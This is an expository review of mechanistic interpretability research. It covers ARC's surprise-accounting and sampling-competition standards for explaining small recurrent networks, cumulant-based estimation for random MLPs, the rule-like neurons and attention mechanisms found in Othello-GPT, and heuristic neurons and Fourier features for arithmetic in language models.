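total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts everything in the explanation that is taken from the network without a reason, such as the sign of a weight or a coincidence between two numbers. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be, given only the explanation.

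ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, or 256 bits. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the surprise of 256 TRUEs in a row falls to about 106 bits, for a total of about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one half is always TRUE. Checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained.

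A lookup table can also be a legitimate explanation by this standard, provided that no other explanation has a lower total.

For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four entries of W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size. Finding which coefficient is larger in the four wedges away from the diagonal adds 4 bits. The near-equality in the other two wedges adds 22, or 11 each, because the probability of a match to one part in 2¹¹ is about 1 in 2¹¹. The calculation is almost exact, so the second term is close to zero and the total is about 40 bits.

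ARC uses the term *full understanding* when the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. That number is hard to determine for a real training run. ARC calls 40 a plausible match because training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal, and it is "relatively comfortable" claiming full understanding here.

### Competing with random samples

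The other standard compares an estimate's squared error with the computation it takes. ARC mostly uses this standard in practice and generally considers it easier to meet. Mechanistic estimates are compared with random sampling, which takes little computation and is hard to beat. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, testing a thousand random sequences typically gives an estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. In the 432-parameter network, this takes only about three million multiplications. A mechanistic method has to do at least as well with the same amount of computation, on average over many networks, because a single estimate could be close by luck.

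ARC conjectures that this is always possible, and calls the conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. *Competing with sampling* states it as follows. Under this conjecture, every network architecture has an estimation procedure, and every setting of the weights has a piece of advice that makes the procedure competitive with sampling. The length of the advice can be at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights. The procedure is competitive if, in the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, it reaches an expected squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² samples would achieve. To rule out advice that just contains the answer, ARC requires the same advice to work for a question chosen at random from a large family of questions about the network.

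The procedure also has to be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network takes *n* bits, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and the first hundred inputs tested all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure connects those hundred inputs with the rest.

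ARC argues that such a cautious procedure could keep up with sampling because any discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 binary inputs outputs 1 half of the time, but the true figure is 49%. Perhaps different gates reuse the same inputs, and the advice can describe the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The advice then only has to identify those ten inputs, and the procedure can check the combinations itself. These examples make the principle plausible but don't prove it.

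Even if the principle is true, it does not imply that compact descriptions exist. The advice may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, and ARC states that it seeks algorithmic rather than human understanding. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique by former ARC researcher Matolcsi, an ARC member says the hope for a trillion-parameter network is a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters.

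### From 32 parameters to 432

The network with 32 parameters finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC could in principle have gone through the network's wedges one by one again, but the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, and every piece adds to the surprise. In a deep enough network, the explanation would contain more bits than the weights, and checking all the pieces would take longer than sampling.

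ARC instead used approximate symmetries, which are changes that leave the network's computation nearly the same, so that one check can replace several. ARC derived two estimates of the accuracy this way, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. They are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network but is less sure than for the smaller one. It also used the analysis to build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

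The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many pieces to check, even with symmetries, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Neurons 2 and 4 depend almost entirely on each other and on the incoming number *x*. After rescaling and rounding their weights, the updates are

new n_2 = ReLU(n_2 + n_4)

new n_4 = ReLU(x − n_2 − n_4)

Call the sum of the two neurons S. Neither can be negative, so the new n_2 is just S. The new n_4 is ReLU(x − S), which equals max(x, S) − S. Adding the two gives

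new S = max(x, S)

S starts at zero, so after every step it is the largest number so far, or zero if all of them were negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number arrived, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which that number raised it.

Three more neurons build on this pair:

new n_7 = ReLU(n_2 + n_4 − x)

new n_6 = ReLU(n_2 − x)

new n_1 = ReLU(n_2 + n_4 + n_6 − n_7 − x)

Neuron 7 compares the running maximum with the latest number. Neuron 6 does almost the same, but it uses the old n_2, which does not yet include the number before the latest one. So neuron 6 holds the maximum of all the numbers except the one before the latest, minus the latest number. In neuron 1, the difference n_6 − n_7 lowers the running maximum to what it would be without the number two places before the latest. ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima.

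With the rounded weights, the sequence 2, 5, 1, 4 produces these activations:

| Number read | n_2 | n_4 | n_7 | n_6 | n_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number does not change it. In the third row, neuron 6 leaves out the 5, and adding back the latest number gives 1 + 1 = 2, the second-largest number so far. In the last row, neuron 1 leaves out the 5, and the same addition gives 0 + 4 = 4, which is again the second-largest.

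Extending this pattern, ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches an accuracy of 99%. This shows that leave-one-out maxima are a good way to solve the task, but it doesn't explain the trained network, which is different. The hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, and therefore 726 parameters instead of 432. The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of sequences and the hand-built one on about 1%, so more than three quarters of the trained network's errors must fall on sequences that the hand-built one gets right.

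ARC gives three reasons why its account of the trained network is incomplete. The analysis covers five neurons whose connections are mostly close to zero, while most of the other 11 have dense connections that don't reduce to a few simple terms. ARC also could not match most of the trained neurons with neurons in the hand-built network. Finally, rounding the weights introduces errors that ARC has not accounted for, and these errors are more significant for neurons that build on other neurons, such as neuron 1. As a result, ARC can't adequately estimate the 95.3% from what it knows.

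This last failure matters most by ARC's standards, and the test seems fair. The description "It computes leave-one-out maxima" is short, readable and partly true, but it doesn't explain why the network gets one sequence in 21 wrong.

### What readers found

ARC invited others to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling. To test a method with little effort, they can add enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then average the method's squared error over many noisy versions. ARC also supplied five more networks with the same architecture but different random starts.

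Two readers reported partial analyses. One, commenting on *AlgZoo*, described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a single formula. After multiplication by the recurrent weights, the value for neuron *n* is approximately

a_n(δ) M_t + b_n(δ) max(S_t, 0)

where M_t is the largest number so far, S_t is now the second-largest, and δ is how many steps ago the largest appeared. The formula explains 99.2% of the variance in these values, though only about 95% on some subsets. It isn't especially short. With two coefficients per neuron for each of up to ten delays, it could need 80 fitted numbers to describe a quarter of the neurons, unless the regular patterns that the reader saw in the coefficients reduce to something simpler. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

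The other reader, Martin Keane, worked on that question and found that the hidden state moves along a spiral from step to step, and that the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, helps the network distinguish the position of the second-largest number from that of the largest. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so probably no small circuit accounts for most of the network's accuracy.

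Setting every number except the two largest to zero made the network easier to study and raised its accuracy to 100%. But the increase suggests that the errors on ordinary sequences come from interference by the other eight numbers, which this simplification removes.

Another participant asked Keane to use the analysis to estimate the network's accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in runs. Keane answered with a method for working out which neurons are active at each step. Once this is known, the remaining steps are all linear and combine into a single matrix. There are 90 such matrices, one for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. Keane was unsure whether this met the request. The formula for the final state uses only the two largest numbers, so on its own it describes the case where the network makes no mistakes, and it can't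 yield the 95.3%.

### Random networks are easier

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights on random inputs. The method extends the single-neuron calculation at the start of this section to whole layers. It tracks cumulants, a family of statistics that starts with means, variances and covariances, and uses each layer's cumulants and the weights to estimate the cumulants of the next layer. Higher-order cumulants describe more complicated relationships among several neurons at once. Including them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

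For a fixed number of layers, each with *n* neurons, the best version takes a factor of *n* less time than sampling to reach the same order of squared error. This result is for very wide networks, so ARC also tested the method at a realistic size, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the best algorithms beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling. But they often took longer to run, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

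The advantage was even greater for rare events. A thousand samples are almost useless for estimating the probability of an event that happens once in 100,000 runs. With a similar amount of computation, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities that low with an error of less than 30%.

These results depend on the weights being random. When they are, each neuron adds up many small, unrelated contributions, so its total is close to a bell curve, and the low-order cumulants capture most of how it differs from one. Training can make particular high-order relationships important. There are far too many of these to track, so an algorithm would need advice about which ones matter, and ARC does not yet have a way to produce that advice. A random network doesn't need it because its weights, although they take a long time to write down, have no structure to explain beyond their being random.

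The 432-parameter network is difficult partly because it is trained, but also for other reasons. It has only 16 hidden neurons, while the theory covers very wide networks. It is also recurrent, and ARC expected even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because using the same weights at every step allows more interesting structure to arise. Depth is also a problem, since ARC's methods for random MLPs break down as the number of layers grows, according to AIcrowd, a platform that runs machine-learning competitions. AIcrowd and ARC have set up a contest to improve these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it is about random networks and does not include the AlgZoo challenge.

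Nobody appears to have met that challenge. As of 12 November 2026, ARC's blog listed no post announcing a solution. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher acknowledged that ARC did not yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" of finding and encoding a network's structure, and wrote that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), ARC's new executive director considered it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but thought there was a less than 50% chance that finding such explanations is tractable.

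## Tracking an Othello board with many local rules

Othello-GPT is a transformer with about 25 million parameters, nearly 60,000 times as many as the network that ARC could not fully explain, which finds the second-largest number. Its task, predicting legal moves in the board game Othello, still has a short, exact description. To test whether a network given only lists of moves would learn to represent the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations*. It did, and researchers have since tried to explain how it works out which discs are where. The best-known proposal is that it uses a bag of heuristics.

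### The game and the network

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more enemy discs between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. All trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a player without a legal move misses a turn.

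The network has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. The tokens don't indicate which squares are neighbours. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training.

Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. Its error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

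### The board inside the network

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes for black, white and empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, while small nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, linear probes are about 99% accurate.

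The network also uses this information. Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe read a different colour on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59).

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same kind of network on simplified versions of Othello. Probes could read the board in every version, but each simplification of the rules made editing it less effective. Their results suggest that, in the standard game, the network compresses the list of moves into a board in its middle layers.

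None of this explains how the network computes the board. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay the game as a person would, updating the board up to 60 times in a row. When a layer processes one move, it can read only what lower layers have computed for earlier moves, so if layer 5 finishes the board for one move, it can't use that board to process the next. The network therefore needs some kind of parallel shortcut, and many different shortcuts could produce a board that probes can read.

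### One rule in detail

In 2024 a team in MATS, a research training programme, published an interim report on this problem. Their best guess was that the network computes the state of the board with many independent rules, each applying to a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also learns a single short algorithm.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note that accompanies the report, traces one rule to neuron 421 in layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts at 0). Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, so A4 is on the top edge, with B4, C4 and D4 below it. The rule is:

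If the last move was A4, and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

Suppose black has just played A4. White moves next, so black discs now count as "theirs" and white discs as "mine". Three possible positions show when the rule works:

| Column before the move | What happens to it | Correct labels for B4 and C4 | Neuron 421 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 white, C4 white, D4 black | B4 and C4 flip to black | theirs, theirs | fires, correctly |
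| B4 empty, C4 white, D4 black | nothing flips | empty, mine | stays silent |
| B4, C4 and D4 white, E4 empty | nothing flips | mine, mine | fires, wrongly |

In the last two cases, A4 is legal only because it traps discs along another line. The rule is a heuristic because it doesn't check whether a black disc closes off the column, so it can't distinguish the first case from the third.

The note checks the rule against 50 games. In 37 of them, both B4 and C4 were "theirs" after A4. In another six, at least one of the two squares was empty, and these were the only games in which the neuron did not fire. In the remaining seven, at least one of the two was "mine" and the neuron fired anyway. Later layers corrected the mistake every time, but in six of the seven the correct label appeared only in layer 3 or 4. So the rule predicts when the internal board will be temporarily wrong.

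The network checks for B4 through neuron 377 in layer 0, which inhibits neuron 421. If B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, three attention heads carry that information forward and switch neuron 377 off, which allows neuron 421 to fire. The note does not trace the corresponding check for C4.

This explanation is satisfying, but the effect it explains is small. In the game where the author first noticed the rule, it accounts for only 20% to 25% of the shift in layer 1 that moves C4 towards "theirs", and other neurons push the same column in the same direction. The MATS team also found that the probe's reading of a square often goes up and down from layer to layer, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were adding up.

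### Matching neurons to rules

The team had broader evidence for the other half of the task, getting from the board to the legal moves. A move to an empty square is legal if, along at least one line from that square, one or more enemy discs are followed by one of the mover's own. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board. The team counted a neuron as on when its activation exceeded a threshold, and looked for neurons that detect one or more patterns for the same move. They scored each neuron by F1, which combines the share of true cases it catches with the share of its detections that are correct (1 is perfect).

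They found 610 neurons with an F1 score above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6 alone, such neurons covered 75% of the patterns. Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there seem to suppress moves. They also found neurons that respond mainly to how many moves have passed. This is useful because some moves, such as corners, can't be legal at the very start.

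Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For every neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether D1 is "theirs". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A tree of this depth can contain up to 15 questions, so the 913 trees could contain almost 14,000. That is far fewer than those neurons' roughly 470,000 input weights, but still a lot to read for less than half of one layer.

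Replacing these neurons with their trees in several layers at once kept the network's accuracy high, while removing the neurons reduced it sharply. In a more specific test, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, either of which makes that square a legal move, and ablated the neurons whose trees match one of the two. If the trees are right, the ablation should affect the network's predictions when that pattern is on the board, but not when only the other one is.

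The results partly supported the trees. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average when the matching pattern was present and by 0.031 when only the other one was. It fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases with the matching pattern and 1.5% of cases with only the other. Leaving out the squares near the centre widened this gap to 7.7% against 0.8%. But even then, the move kept more than 1% of its probability in over 90% of cases, so other mechanisms must also be supporting it, as Singh and colleagues also conclude.

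*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) studied a smaller network for 6×6 Othello. It replaced each MLP layer with a long list of sparse features and fitted deeper trees to them. The trees reached an F1 score above 0.99 for 58% of the features in the first layer but only 2% in the last. In Othello-GPT, the most rule-like neurons are in layers 5 and 6. The networks and thresholds differ too much for a direct comparison, but neither study found short rules for all the neurons or features it examined.

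### Where the network fails

A complete list of the network's rules should predict which illegal moves it will make. The MATS team suggested that the network's rare errors might occur in unusual positions that the heuristics handle badly, but left this for future work. Nobody seems to have traced the errors to particular rules.

The error rate also depends on how it is measured. The network's top prediction is almost always legal, but *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows over the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The paper divides these moves into those on occupied squares, those that trap nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player.

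A version trained on games between human experts is much less reliable. Li and colleagues report that its top prediction is illegal 5% of the time. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which this version treated a move as legal after one opening but illegal after another that leads to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when even a small fraction of its moves was replaced with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have this problem, so any list of rules for Othello-GPT has to specify what data the network was trained on.

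### Copied colours and a failed hypothesis

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Jim Maar (2025) found evidence for a less local mechanism. Most attention heads attend either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's, in proportions that barely change from game to game. Maar proposes that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions in the move list, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. The result is roughly the disc's colour after its last flip, so the MLP layers only have to account for the newest move.

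In one of Maar's examples, the network labels D3 "yours" at move 19, although a flip at move 16 should have made it "mine". The attention heads in layer 1 use information from move 16 to correct the label. Then neuron 1411 in the same layer detects that move 19 has flipped D3 again and changes the label back to "yours".

Maar tested the copying mechanism on 64,000 games by keeping only the parts of the activations that the mechanism should need. The resulting colours agreed with those from the real attention layers 82% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move number and region of the board. Maar considers the mechanism a rough approximation. It is a much shorter description than a list of rules for individual squares, but it covers only the attention layers. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also describes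 a case where attention heads combine an earlier board with the latest update.

Maar hypothesized that the MLP layers flip discs using similarly simple rules, each consisting of a square that is already "yours", a direction, and the number of "mine" discs to flip between that square and the new disc. Neuron 1411 seemed to fit this hypothesis, since its weights suggested that it responds to moves on F5, G6 or H7 that flip the diagonal back to C2. Maar assigned a neuron to a rule if the neuron's average activation was sufficiently higher when the rule applied. Most rules had at most a handful of neurons, and some had none.

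The test ablated all the neurons in a layer except those assigned to the rules that applied to the current move. If the hypothesis were correct, the remaining neurons should have flipped the right discs. In the early layers, keeping these neurons worked no better than ablating every neuron. It worked better only in later layers, where the rules had so many neurons that the ablation left much of the layer intact.

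Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons perform interpretable rules, and notes that the code may have had a bug. The result is stronger evidence against exact flipping rules than against heuristics in general. The rule for A4 does not fit Maar's template, because it never checks for the disc that closes off the line. A network built from many such approximate rules could fail Maar's test and still be a bag of heuristics.

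Maar also removed everything from the last MLP layer's input except the outputs of layer 0 and the last attention layer, and the model's top prediction was still legal more than 99.9% of the time. Most of what the middle layers contribute must therefore pass through the last attention layer. This complicates the account of legal moves, because if neurons in layers 4 to 6 simply added their outputs to the logits, the last MLP layer should need those outputs in its input.

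### A long list or a short generator

Even if the network runs on a thousand local rules, its description could still be short. One reader of the interim report compared the network to a short program that checks for legal moves with a few nested loops. If all the checks ran at once, they would look like many unrelated local computations. Modular addition is an example, with one rule copied at many phases.

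One rule generates the MATS team's whole list of legal-move patterns. Each pattern starts at an empty square, runs in one of the eight directions over one or more enemy discs, and ends at one of the mover's own discs. Such a pattern fits on the board in 168 ways for each horizontal or vertical direction and in 91 ways for each diagonal one, which gives 4 × 168 + 4 × 91 = 1,036 patterns.

But this describes Othello. It describes the network only if the network applies the template uniformly. If the network's thresholds, shortcuts or gaps differ between squares, the description has to include the template and all the exceptions, and the exceptions could make up most of its length.

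Finding neurons tied to particular squares doesn't show whether Othello-GPT learned a general template for its rules. The model doesn't share weights between squares, so it would need separate copies of a rule even if it had learned the template perfectly. Some game-playing programs have such sharing built in. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022), for example, uses the same weight for a pattern wherever it appears on the board and however it is rotated or reflected.

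A researcher could measure how similar the copies are by shifting, rotating and reflecting the rule for A4 to every place where it fits, then checking whether the network responds equally strongly and misfires in the same situations. A stricter test would fit one template to half of the squares and use it to predict the network's responses, including its mistakes, at the other half. If this worked nearly as well as fitting every square separately, a short description could generate the network's rules.

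At least some exceptions seem likely. D4 is one of the four centre squares, which are never empty, so the rule for A4 can push D4 towards "theirs" without checking whether it is occupied. The same rule shifted to column 1 would sometimes assign a colour to an empty square. The MATS team reported that the rule does not carry over to other parts of the board. The rule has seven exact counterparts by rotation and reflection, such as the one that starts at H4 and runs upwards. These would be the fairest places to look for copies.

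The other evidence also weakly suggests that the rules are uneven. A quarter of the patterns had no accurate single-move neuron in layers 4 to 6, and the ablations by Singh and colleagues worked less well near the centre. Gaps alone would take little text to describe, since listing which patterns have a neuron takes at most about 840 bits, or roughly 100 characters. Describing differences in strength and in the conditions for misfiring could take far more. Zhang counted 2,907 distinct rules among 2,938 features in the last layer of the 6×6 network, but counted the same rule at two squares as two rules, so the count can't show whether a template generates them.

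The clearest evidence of shared structure is in how the network represents the board. Ordinary linear probes need 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these with a code for each square, a code for each state, and one shared way of combining the two. Their version used 57.5% as many parameters and was still 99% accurate, compared with 85% for a generic compression method of the same size. About 60% of the squares with the most similar codes were neighbours on the board. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself uses this scheme, and they did not study how it updates the board.

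A network can represent the board similarly for two games that update it by different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two versions of Othello at once, including one that removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Probes for one version could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that version's own probes.

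No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how uniform the rules themselves are. The decision trees that Singh and colleagues released would be a good starting point because they already describe hundreds of neurons in terms of named squares.

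## Adding and subtracting short numbers in language models

Unlike Othello-GPT, which learned only one game, a language model learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. Several teams have tried to describe how such models add and subtract numbers of up to three digits. One team describes a bag of heuristics and has catalogued thousands of them. Others describe waves, a helix, or two parallel calculations.

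### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open language models without training them further on arithmetic, concentrating on Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights. This model reads every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token, so a prompt such as "226 - 68 =" has four tokens and the answer, 158, is a single token. The prompts used numbers from 0 to 300 and covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division. Llama3-8B gets 97% of the additions and 96% of the subtractions right.

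The team used activation patching to look for the circuit. They ran the model on one prompt, such as "226 - 68 =", but replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output on a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 38 more likely or 158 less likely, the component mattered. They repeated the test for every head and MLP layer at every position, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

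In the arithmetic circuit, the first MLP layer adds information about each number at its token, such as whether the number is above 100 or ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy information to the position of the equals sign. One head copies the first number, another the operator and a third the second number. From layer 16 onwards, the MLP layers at that position combine the information and raise the logit of the answer. A linear probe can read the answer accurately at the equals sign, but not at any earlier position.

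The circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations when the team replaces everything else with its average activation. Faithfulness here is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, so it equals 1 whenever the model is right. It can also be close to 1 when the model is wrong, because a right answer with 97% of the highest logit still scores 0.97. A score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the problems right. The circuit is also large. For addition and subtraction it includes only six attention heads, but it also includes every MLP layer, and these hold most of the model's weights.

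To shrink the circuit, the team patched single neurons in the later layers and found that 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, so the team treated the four operations as separate circuits.

### Sorting the neurons into rules

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for all pairs of numbers, to see which inputs it responds to. To see what it does in response, they used the *logit lens*, a method that converts a neuron's output weights directly into logits and so shows which tokens the neuron promotes. These are some of the neurons they describe:

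| Neuron | Operation | Responds to | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 24, no. 12439 | subtraction | answers from 150 to 180 | numbers in that range |
| Layer 30, no. 8806 | subtraction | two equal numbers | 0 |
| Layer 29, no. 1647 | subtraction | answers divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 and others |
| Layer 31, no. 2919 | addition | answers with 6 as the tens digit | 164, 163, 464, 363 and others |
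| Layer 16, no. 10226 | addition | numbers up to about 100 | 922, 169, 322 and others, with no clear pattern |

The first neuron helps with 226 − 68 because the answer, 158, is in its range. It promotes every number in that range, so it can't determine the answer alone. Other neurons respond to other features of the problem, such as 226 being even. On this account, the model answers 158 because the neurons' small contributions add up to more for 158 than for any other number. The last neuron in the table responds to the numbers in the problem but doesn't promote plausible answers. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons *indirect heuristics* and think they often supply information to later layers.

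After examining many of these plots, the team defined five types of heuristic. A neuron can respond to a range, to a remainder (such as 2 after division by 5), to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers. Neurons of the fifth type, which occurs only in division, promote a small set of unrelated answers. A program then compared every neuron with every rule of these types. For a rule that applied to 1,000 prompts, for example, the program took the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron was most active (or, for rules about answers, contributed most to the right answer) and gave the neuron that rule's label if at least 60% of them fit the rule.

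By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic. The 60% threshold is stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. A neuron that responded at random would score about 50% on "the first number is even", which applies to about half of all prompts, but close to zero on a narrow rule, such as one about two equal numbers. The team had no independent way to check the labels, and chose the threshold by estimating by hand how many errors of each kind it produced.

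The result is a catalogue of about 2,900 labelled neurons per operation. Those neurons have about 36 million weights in total, so the catalogue is much shorter than what it describes, and each entry is easy to understand. But the entries leave out how active a neuron becomes, how strongly it promotes each answer, and which prompts it should respond to but doesn't.

### Removing the heuristics

The team tested the labels with two ablation experiments. In the first, they set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that the heuristic applies to and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95% to about 66%. It usually fell by less on the other prompts. According to Nikankin and colleagues, the model still answered most matching prompts correctly because some neurons fail to respond to prompts that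 fit their rule and because other heuristics still support the right answer.

In the second experiment, the team took a prompt and used only its two numbers and the correct answer to list the heuristics that should apply. They then removed the neurons that best fitted those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to other heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

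This second result is good evidence that the labels are meaningful, because a reader with the catalogue could have picked the right neurons without running the model on that prompt. But it doesn't show that the heuristics form a bag, because removing neurons that carried out successive steps of a procedure could also cause failures.

### Why the catalogue predicts mistakes poorly

If the model runs on these heuristics, its mistakes should come from them too. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, though the team had expected fewer. However, the heuristic neurons' total contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly higher for the prompts that the model got right. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its heuristics promote the right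 answer too weakly.

That may be true, but a small difference between averages doesn't help much in predicting a particular mistake. The total also leaves out the support for wrong answers. Suppose the heuristics give the right answer 10 units of support in one problem and 12 in another. If the strongest wrong answer gets 9 units in the first and 13 in the second, the model gets only the first one right. Extra matching heuristics don't necessarily help either. When the right answer is 158, a neuron for answers from 150 to 180 also promotes 157 and 159.

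Somebody who has only the catalogue can't get even this weak signal, because the team had to run the model and record how active each neuron was to calculate the totals. The catalogue lists which neurons should respond to 226 − 68, but a neuron listed for even first numbers might not respond in this case. A list that predicted errors would need to include those exceptions and the strength of every push, which would make it far longer.

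The catalogue is no better at predicting when the ability appears in training. The team followed Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 training steps to 143,000. The final heuristic neurons took on their roles gradually, and at the intermediate stages those already in place accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. But the version at 23,000 steps was the earliest saved one that was good at arithmetic, so these results show only how the heuristics developed after the model had acquired the ability.

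### Waves that add up to an answer

Other descriptions are shorter because they don't go neuron by neuron. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on sums of two numbers up to 260, using prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". The model reached 99.7% accuracy on sums it had not seen.

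The team looked at what each layer adds to the logits of the numbers from 0 to 520. They used Fourier analysis to break this pattern into regular waves that run along the number line. A few waves were stronger than the rest, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with some much longer ones. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 promotes all even numbers, and one with period 10 peaks at every number ending in 8. A long wave promotes numbers in a broad range around 108. The sum of the five strongest waves in the final logits is highest at 108.

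The team then removed long or short waves from the outputs of the MLP layers, the attention layers or both. These were the accuracies:

| Waves removed | From MLP layers | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

So the MLP layers contribute most to estimating the answer's size, and the attention layers contribute more to its last digit. The model's mistakes fit this division. Removing long waves from the MLP layers tended to make the answer wrong by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct, while removing short waves from the attention layers made it wrong by less than 6. The description therefore predicts what kind of mistake a damaged model will make, much as the Pizza formula did for modular addition. The undamaged model makes too few mistakes to test the description in the same way.

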